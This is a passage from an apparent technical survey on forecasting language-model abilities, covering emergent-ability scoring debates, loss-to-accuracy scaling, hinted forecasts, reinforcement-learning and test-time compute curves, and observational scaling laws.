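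"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported on it appeared under one of two scoring methods. One was exact match, and the other gave credit on a multiple-choice question only if the right option had the highest probability. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic results, because a very common scoring method would accompany most of the jumps even if it didn't cause them. Stronger evidence is that some jumps disappeared when the paper rescored LaMDA, a Google model, on the same tasks using the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

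### What the scoring argument leaves unexplained

Sometimes only a perfect answer is useful. A program with one wrong token may not run, so the jump in exact match matters to the person who needs the program, whatever causes it. The formula makes the jump predictable in principle, but a forecaster would need to know the loss on that task's answers. Real errors are also not independent, since a model that has found the right method tends to get the rest of the answer right.

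Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They measured the loss on the correct answers to six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise.

They also objected that many of the jumps occur in classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and errors have no chance to build up over a long string. There the scoring argument depends on a threshold instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the score on such a test as the probability that some underlying quantity, *Z*, exceeds a cutoff, τ:

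$$\text{score}=P(Z>\tau)$$

If a model's *Z* rises smoothly and the questions are about equally hard, the model passes the cutoff on most of them at nearly the same size, so the average score jumps. The book recommends checks before calling an ability emergent, such as using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompt and removing the worked examples. It also suggests looking for changes inside the model that come before the jump.

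Du and colleagues ran one of these checks on MMLU and still found the jump. The average probability that their models gave to the right option stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. The Brier score improved earlier, but the models were not necessarily getting better at the questions. A model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers if it stops guessing confidently and gives each of four options a probability of 25%.

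Some tasks also require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Changing how the task is scored would not let a shallower network solve it.

The dispute is partly about how to define "emergent". The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows steady progress. For forecasting, it matters more whether anyone can find such a measure before the jump in scores and use it to predict when the jump will come.

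### Why models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities

Pretraining loss itself is one candidate for such a measure. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all with the same architecture and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested them on 12 sets of questions, and tested three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, at many points during training. When they plotted scores against loss, the scores of models of different sizes fell on the same curves. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one trained briefly if both had reached the same loss. On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, including MMLU and GSM8K, models of every size stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, a threshold that applies only to this text and this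 way of splitting it into tokens.

A likely reason is that the training text determines what there is to learn, and the loss measures how much of it a model has learned. Eric Michaud and colleagues theorize that models learn skills in order, starting with those that are useful most often. If that were exactly right, two models with the same loss on the same text would have the same skills.

The match between loss and task scores seems to hold widely when the data stay the same. In their 2026 work on small models, Lourie and colleagues cite a study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which it held across changes in model size, training settings, architecture and tokenizer. Lourie and colleagues also checked two architectures that place the normalisation steps differently, and the scores of both followed the same trend. A developer choosing between architectures can therefore compare their losses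 and leave the task scores until later.

A developer choosing between training texts cannot rely on loss alone to predict task scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to score when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models scored much higher than RedPajama models with the same loss. RedPajama probably contains more code, which would lower its models' loss on code without helping them with HellaSwag. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better.

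The relationship between loss and task scores can also differ between kinds of network. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues on artificial text, an LSTM had a slightly worse loss than a transformer but was 11 points more accurate. This can happen because loss is an average over tokens, and two models may reach the same loss by doing well on different ones.

### Two-step forecasts

If loss predicts scores and compute predicts loss, a forecaster can chain the two together. The first step is an ordinary scaling law from compute to loss. The second fits a curve from loss, *L*, to accuracy, *Q*, usually an S-shaped one:

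$$Q=b+\frac{a}{1+e^{\,k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here *b* is the score from guessing, *a* is how far the score can rise above that, *L*₀ is the loss at the midpoint and *k* sets the curve's steepness. A steep curve magnifies errors from the first step. With invented values of 1 for *a* and 20 for *k*, an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss near the midpoint becomes an error of about 5 percentage points in accuracy.

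The second step also needs a regular relationship between loss and score, and many tasks don't have one. Lourie, Hu and Cho reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. As the loss fell, scores on the rest got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a clear trend, or showed no trend.

The 39% depends on the particular experiments as much as on the tasks. When the three researchers compared ten of the tasks with results from another project, three showed clearly different patterns. CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project and followed a clean trend in the other, possibly because the projects offered different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project only because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Better experiments might raise the share,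 but a forecaster has to check that a task scales regularly before relying on a fitted curve.

### Predicting the score directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss and fitted accuracy straight to training compute, *C*:

$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero. *A* and α differ for each benchmark. Suppose α is 0.2 and a model gets 10% of the answers right. The formula would give an accuracy of 0.3% for a model with a hundredth of the compute, 23% for one with ten times the compute, 40% for a hundred times and 56% for a thousand times. The curve starts nearly flat, steepens, then flattens again as it approaches 100%.

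Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted the data and do not offer a theory of why it does, but it is what we would expect from the argument about strict scoring. If the exact-match score *Q* is *e*^(−*n*ℓ), then −log *Q* is *n* times the loss on each answer token, and it falls as a power of compute if that loss does. Under a formula of this kind, the jump is an ordinary result of a smooth trend.

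The Apple team trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to runs that used at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much compute. In a comparison across benchmarks, the average error was 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method, which Meta had used for Llama 3, were off by 4.4 and 4.7 points. The team attributes the difference to errors that build up from one step to the next.

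This seems to contradict the finding that most tasks scale unpredictably, but the two studies were done under different conditions. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe, with a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. They also excluded scores within 5 points of random guessing from the fit because those scores were too noisy. They acknowledge that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. When they trained on C4 alone instead of a mixture that included code and mathematics, the models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics, so there was no trend to fit. Their forecasts also don't cover post-training, which can change scores a great deal.

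The 6.7-fold extrapolation is also much smaller than the 300-fold forecasts of loss. The direct method works best when the smaller models can already do the task a little, which is also when forecasting is easiest.

### Learning to forecast from past training runs

All these methods assume that accuracy follows a particular formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, instead trained a small neural network to make the forecasts. They used data from 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, with scores on 66 tasks at many points in each run. The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual tokens of test text, and predicts a range for the score at any later point.

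The network's average error on runs it had not trained on was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to the loss. The curves were given the true loss at the later point, which a real forecaster would have to predict. The network also did well on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on tasks left out of its training. Given the early part of two runs, it picked the one that would end with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curves.

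These errors look small partly because the scores did not vary much. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training runs gave an error of 3.9 points. The fitted curve did only slightly better, at 3.6, while the network's error was 2.0. The network kept about 90% of its advantage when it was not given the loss, so most of the benefit came from the trend in the run's own earlier scores.

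That makes the tool useful for deciding whether to continue a run that has started. It cannot forecast the performance of a model ten times larger before training starts, because it needs data from the first 20% of the run. Hu and colleagues also tested it only on classification tasks, and scores for written answers may behave differently.

### How hints make a hard test easier

When every affordable model scores near zero, none of these methods has much to work with. This was the case with the Delphi ladder on GSM8K, where every model trained with less than 10²² FLOP got between 0.5% and 2% of the problems right. *Hinted Scaling Laws*, from a group at Stanford University, deals with this by giving the models graded amounts of help. A hint level, *H*, sets the amount, and *H* = 0 is the original test. The group tried three kinds of help:

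- **Truncation** puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt. At *H* = 0.3, the model sees the first 30% and has to continue.
- **Masking** puts the whole solution in the prompt but replaces some of the words with a blank marker. At *H* = 0.3, a random 30% of the words are visible.
- **Logit mixing** combines the model with a stronger one, called the teacher, as it writes. A logit is the raw score that a network gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The method adds *H* times the teacher's logits to the model's own and then samples a token.

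In the first two methods, the group removed the final answer from the solution so that the model could not simply copy it. To see how the third works, suppose a model gives "8" a logit of 2 and the correct "6" a logit of 1, while the teacher gives them 0 and 3. Alone, the model would choose "6" 27% of the time. At *H* = 0.5 the sums are 2 for "8" and 2.5 for "6", and the chance of "6" rises to 62%. (These figures are invented and assume that there are no other candidates.)

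With all three methods, accuracy generally rose smoothly with the amount of help, and larger models mostly stayed ahead of smaller ones. The group then fitted a single formula to all the models and hint levels at once:

$$Q(C,H)=\max\!\Big(F,\;B+(A-B)\,\sigma\big(\beta_1\log_{10}C+\beta_2H+\beta_3\big)\Big)\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and *B* and *A* rescale it to run between a lower and an upper limit. *F* is a floor, so accuracy can stay flat until the model or the hint is good enough. To forecast a large model's score on the original test, a researcher fits the formula to small models with hints, then enters the large model's compute and sets *H* to zero.

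### Forecasting across a thousandfold increase in compute

The group used logit mixing to fit the formula to Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, then forecast the GSM8K score of the model trained with 10²³ FLOP. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%. An S-shaped curve fitted to the same smaller models' scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including models trained with up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

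They also used truncation and masking on families of released models from Qwen and Gemma, testing them on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard exam covering many fields. Across all the families and tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. One ordinary forecast, based on the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on AIME. It scored 12%, so the forecast was off by 88 points. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

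An error of 88 points is as much evidence about the ordinary method as about hints, because almost any rising curve fits two scores close to zero. Two-step forecasts are a harder test. When fitted only to the smaller Delphi models, they predicted a score near zero for the largest one and missed by 16 to 24 points. Adding 11 stronger models from other developers fixed the step from loss to accuracy, but small errors in the predicted loss still caused large errors in the score. A company training a model stronger than any public base model would not have such reference models.

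Not every way of making a test easier helps. As a control, the group gave the model credit for the right answer with probability *H* and otherwise let it answer as usual. At *H* = 0.5, any model that would otherwise score zero scores 50%, however close it was to solving the problems. A useful hint has to distinguish between such models. Partial solutions do, because a better model gets further with the same start.

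This also makes hints useful for comparing weak models. On AIME, one hinted attempt per problem ranked seven models that scored below 1% about as accurately as five attempts without hints.

### Help in the prompt as a substitute for scale

The formula adds a term for compute to a term for help, so more of one can make up for less of the other. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 5, raising *H* by 0.2 would have the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. This factor is a kind of compute-equivalent gain, measured for a precise amount of help. When the group plotted the combinations of compute and help that gave the same accuracy, they got roughly parallel diagonal lines, as the formula implies, though some bent near the floor.

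Hints can have a large effect. Every Delphi model trained with 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP or more scored above 7% on GSM8K when shown half the words of the solution. Without hints, the models scored near zero until training compute reached 10²² FLOP, about 1,100 times as much. Two models that both score zero without hints can therefore differ greatly in how much help they need.

The trade-off between hints and model size does not apply to prompts in general, because a partial solution contains information about the particular problem that an instruction such as "think step by step" lacks. A small model with a hint also matches a larger one only on that test, and may lack the larger model's other abilities.

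A model also has to be able to use the help. Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOP got at most 12% under truncation, even when given the whole solution except the answer. On the ladder, forecasts from masking alone were much too low and those from truncation alone were much too high, and only their average did well. The group therefore turned to logit mixing, in which a teacher steers the model's output token by token, so the model does not have to understand a hint. The most accurate Delphi forecast relied more on this steering than on help in the prompt.

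### Limits of hinted forecasts

Logit mixing requires a teacher that splits text into tokens the same way as the model and is much better at the task. For Delphi, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the solution in its prompt. For the Qwen and Gemma families, the teacher had to be a larger member of the same family. It often referred openly to the hint in its answers, and the forecasts were poor.

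The same hint level can also help a weak model more than a strong one. A weak model spreads its probability over many tokens, so the teacher can easily change which token is chosen. A stronger model's choice is harder to change, even when it is wrong. In the Qwen2.5 family, some smaller models scored higher than larger ones at intermediate hint levels. The group found a correction that mostly fixed this, but they designed it after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME.

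The Delphi result also took more data than a single ladder usually provides. The group trained extra copies of the smaller models from different random starting points and averaged their scores. The average error across nine forecasts from different parts of the ladder was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 when most compute budgets had only one model, as in the original ladder. Delphi was also the only true scaling ladder in the study, since models in a released family can differ in more than size.

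All three methods need a correct solution to every problem, with reasoning a model can follow. GSM8K comes with solutions, but for the other two tests the group had to generate them with leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They left out any Humanity's Last Exam question for which they could not generate a correct solution. Hints can therefore help a developer forecast when a new series of models will be able to do something that people or existing models can already do, but they cannot be used on a problem that nobody has solved.

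## Compute spent after pretraining

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, released about a year apart, had almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 was far more capable. A forecast based on that loss would have missed most of the improvement. OpenAI had trained o3 with a large amount of reinforcement learning, and o3 also uses more compute for each answer because it reasons at length first. Both uses of compute have their own scaling curves, which researchers understand less well than the one for pretraining.

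### GPT-4o and o3

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe the data as the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, kept out of training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study, replied two weeks later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these figures:

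| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large. On a comparable scale in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4.5, a larger model without built-in reasoning, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. It still scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so better pretraining probably helped too.

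Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability, but not an upper one.

The losses come from a small sample of code, so the models could still differ in how well they predict other text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also mentions a concern that the series may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, so it should not affect the comparison with o3.

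The comparison does not show how much of the 22 points came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer answers. OpenAI says it trains its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, so the same training improved the models' reasoning and taught them to make use of longer reasoning.

### Training on checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own text and receives a reward based on the result. To train reasoning models this way, developers mostly choose problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or coding tasks with tests.

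Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a typical version of the method. At each step, the model attempts 48 mathematics problems 16 times each, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A program scores every attempt, and the algorithm compares each score, *r*, with the average for the same problem:

$$\text{advantage}_i=r_i-\bar{r}$$

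If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets 4 of its 16 attempts right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable.

If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will succeed at least once in 16 attempts only about 15% of the time. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore depends on pretraining to produce a model that sometimes succeeds. It can still build new abilities gradually, since a model that gets better at easier problems may start to solve harder ones sometimes.

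### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) looking for a scaling law for this stage. They held out 1,000 problems, measured the share of attempts the model got right as training went on, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here *R*₀ is the initial success rate, *A* is the ceiling the success rate approaches, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

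The following invented numbers illustrate the practical difference from a power law. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the midpoint after 10,000 GPU-hours, with *B* equal to 1. The table compares this curve with two others that match it at 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. One is a power law for the failure rate with no floor, and the other adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute.

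| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Power law | Equal gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 68% | 73% |
| 10,000,000 | 60% | 77% | 89% |

A developer with only the first two measurements could not tell which curve was right. A hundred times more compute would add less than 4 points on the S-shaped curve, but 21 or 33 on the others. The third curve must fail eventually, because it would soon pass 100%.

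Well past its midpoint, the S-shaped curve also approximately follows a power law, with the gap between the success rate and the ceiling shrinking roughly as compute to the power −*B*. But *B* is 1 in the example, while the corresponding exponent in Kaplan and colleagues' law for pretraining loss is about 0.05. With *B* at 1, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 90% of the remaining gap, so the model soon has almost nothing left to gain.

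### How far the curve can be extended

Khatri and colleagues tested the curve on their best recipe, called ScaleRL. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted the curve to the first 50,000. The rest of the run followed the prediction closely. A larger mixture-of-experts model also matched a curve fitted to its first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000.

These extrapolations cover factors of about two and three, whereas Marin's forecast of pretraining loss covered a factor of 300. They also predict the later part of a run from its earlier part, not how a new, larger model will respond to the same training.

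The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because small rounding differences between the software that wrote the answers and the software that updated the weights had been disrupting training. Some methods did better than others at small compute budgets but had lower ceilings. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling.

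The base model also matters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, notes that the mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The runs also reused one fixed set of about 52,000 problems. A fitted ceiling therefore applies only to one model, recipe and set of problems, and a developer can raise it by changing any of them.

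The ceiling may be hard to see in shorter runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. It compared the S-shaped curve with a law in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the observed data almost perfectly. Their predictions were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier. These results don't show which law would hold if compute increased a hundredfold.

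### Repeated attempts

A developer can also leave the weights alone and spend more compute on each question. The simplest way is to have the model try several times. If each attempt is independent and has a probability *p* of being right, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one right answer is therefore:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. About 300 attempts would raise that to 95%. A model that almost always fails on a single attempt may therefore solve the problem most of the time when given a few hundred attempts.

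If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, sampling a hundred attempts helps only if someone can recognise the right answer. Picking one of the attempts at random gives the same 1% chance as a single attempt. A majority vote works when the right answer is the most common one, but if the right answer turns up 1% of the time and one wrong answer turns up 5% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer.

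Even a fairly good checker may not be enough. Suppose a program accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. The chance that this answer is right is:

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

If 1% of attempts are right and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right only about half the time. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right about 9% of the time. Extra attempts don't improve either figure, because they add right and wrong accepted answers in the same proportion. Repeated sampling is therefore most useful for tasks like writing proofs in a formal language, where the check is nearly perfect, and least useful for tasks like giving business advice.

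Applying the formula to an average score is also risky. A model that scores 1% on a benchmark may have a 1% chance of solving each question, in which case it would solve about 63% of them given a hundred attempts at each. Or it may always solve one question in a hundred and never solve the others, so that its score would stay at 1% however many attempts it had. Real benchmarks are usually somewhere between the two, so the gain has to be measured.

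### Longer reasoning, and when it does harm

Separate attempts start from scratch, while a longer chain of thought can build on its earlier steps, check them and change course. Accuracy usually rises by a similar amount each time the compute is multiplied by the same factor, until it levels off. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found this trend in the chart OpenAI published with o1, where using about a hundred times more compute for each answer raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from roughly 20% to 80%. He found similar slopes for several other models and tests, though some levelled off earlier.

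Longer reasoning can also make answers worse, as Gema and colleagues found on the new tasks they introduced in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. One task is to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple, an orange, and an irrelevant probability that the apple is of a certain variety. The extra detail distracted Claude models more as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distraction but tended to apply familiar solutions to problems that only looked like well-known ones.

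In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With little reasoning, they relied sensibly on hours of study. When they reasoned for longer, they gave weight to plausible but less useful facts, such as sleep and stress. Putting worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

The researchers built these tasks to expose failures, so the results do not show how often longer reasoning hurts performance in ordinary use. The models tested were also from 2025, and newer ones may be better at stopping at the right point. Still, the results show that performance can fall as reasoning gets longer, which a curve fitted only to competition mathematics would not predict.

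### Are the gains too expensive to continue?

In October 2025, Ord argued that progress from both reinforcement learning and compute used at answering time would soon become much more expensive. In OpenAI's charts, accuracy on AIME appeared to rise from about 33% to 66% with a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, half as fast as it rose with compute used at answering time. At that rate, matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute per answer would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

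Developers could at first afford large increases in reinforcement learning because they started from so little of it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that leading developers were close to this point, and that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from enabling longer chains of thought. The developer pays for the longer chains every time someone uses the model.

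The arithmetic is sound, but the slope is uncertain, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and the charts covered only one kind of test. The argument also assumes that a given improvement always takes roughly the same amount of compute. Khatri and colleagues showed that a better training recipe can get more from the same compute, and a stronger base model can need less. Ord also treated pretraining as stalled, but Cotra and colleagues found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. According to Faisal, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

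The cost of each use may not stay high either. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues, in reply to Ord, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Smaller models eventually match older, larger ones, partly because developers can train them on reasoning written by the best models. Ord's figures on running costs could not show this fall because they covered only models that were the best available at release.

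A second dispute concerns the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes human experts. Ord found moderate evidence that the cost of an hour of work was rising for the best models. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues the opposite. A more detailed analysis on Redwood's blog estimated the cost of each successful attempt and divided it by what a person would charge for the same task. For tasks near the longest each model could complete half the time, the ratio was about 3% for current models and had not risen as models improved.

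Much of the disagreement comes from how the two sides calculated cost. Ord took the spending limit per task at which a model's time horizon levelled off, and divided it by the time horizon. But the limit has to be high enough for the longest tasks the model can solve, which cost far more than typical ones. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, yet needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon in that range.

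The strongest evidence against Ord's view is that a spending limit hardly changed the rate of progress. With no limit, the time horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024, and the rate was nearly the same when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of a person's fee. If higher spending had driven the progress, the limit should have slowed it substantially. However, the costs are estimates from token counts and list prices, and models may succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap. The analysis also covers only the cost of running models, so it does not address Ord's argument about the cost of reinforcement learning.

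### Where progress sped up

If compute after pretraining drives recent gains, progress should have accelerated most on tasks with checkable answers. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, which has models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and compared how well they predicted the next six months.

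Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in the first three. Two straight lines described the data best, one for models without built-in reasoning and one for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also links faster growth in the ECI to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing cannot separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of compute at answering time, because developers increased both within the same few months. Several other accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well as the two lines, so the study does not settle how fast future progress will be.

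WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, which limits how much they can gain from repeated attempts. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of setting. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

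The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Work that is harder to check, such as legal advice or scientific judgement, may have improved more slowly, and none of the four measures would show it.

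## Measurements of released models and the laboratories' loss curves

Released models are harder to compare than the models in a scaling ladder, because companies do not release them to answer scientific questions. But there are thousands of them, and training some took far more compute than any public ladder. Outside researchers compare the models' test scores to estimate how capability grows with compute and how fast it has grown from year to year. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published the pretraining losses of their own models over several years, data that outsiders had rarely seen.

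### A scaling law without new training runs

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto studied scaling using the standard benchmark scores of about a hundred public models, instead of training a series of models of increasing size. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single number for each model, roughly its general ability, accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores.

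Within one family of models, such as Llama 2, this ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. If *S* is a model's ability and *C* its compute, a simplified version of the law is:

$$S=\theta_{\text{family}}\log C+\nu_{\text{family}}$$

The score on a harder task then follows an S-shaped curve as *S* rises. Each family has its own slope θ and starting point ν, because some developers get more ability from the same compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older family needs 10²³ FLOP to reach an ability that a newer family reaches with 10²². A single line fitted to all the models would not show this tenfold difference, and could slope downwards if the older family had the larger models.

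Ruan and colleagues used weaker models and GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that need many actions in a row. This method works only after someone has trained the model and run the simpler tests. To predict a model's ability from compute alone, a forecaster needs the slope and starting point for its model family, and a new training recipe in effect starts a new family.

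### The best scores at each level of compute

A company planning a model may care more about what good post-training can achieve than about the average result. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this from about 5,000 existing test results and about 2,000 new ones. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated a capability boundary, the score that only about 2% of post-trained models exceed. They did not use the highest score because outliers were common.

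To find the boundary, they fitted an S-shaped curve with a lopsided penalty. If a model scores *y* and the curve predicts *ŷ*, the penalty, apart from some smoothing, is:

$$\text{penalty}=\begin{cases}0.98\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y>\hat y\\ 0.02\,(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y\le\hat y\end{cases}$$

Predicting a score 10 points too low costs 49 times as much as predicting it 10 points too high, so the best curve runs above nearly all the models. At 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times GPT-3's training compute, it gives these scores:

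| Benchmark | Estimated boundary |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% |
| BBH (hard tasks from BIG-Bench) | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH) | 53.9% |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% |

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a curve fitted to models from one period held for models released in the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. More new models than intended scored above the curve on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval.

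Each test of that stability looked only about three months ahead, and only at levels of compute that both periods covered, so none involved extrapolating to larger models. Knowing the compute also helped only modestly. The S-shaped curve missed the intended share by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

Base models were close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but well below it on MATH and IFEval, where post-training made a large difference. Base models with more compute fairly often scored lower than smaller ones, while the boundary rose much more consistently. A base model's score is therefore a poor guide to how well it can perform after post-training.

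The boundary can become outdated quickly. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its Think version scored 96.2 on MATH. About a quarter of MATH problems are at Level 5, so even if all the model's mistakes were on those, it solved at least 85% of them, compared with a boundary of 54%. Some of this gap may come from differences in prompts and in how long the models could reason. As Zhang and colleagues note, a new kind of recipe could raise the boundary at the same compute, and researchers would then have to refit the curve.

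### Changing recipes, benchmark practice and unknown compute

Training recipes improve every year, so a curve fitted to models from different years overstates the effect of compute. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiment, switching from 2019 to 2025 training text helped as much as a twelvefold increase in compute.

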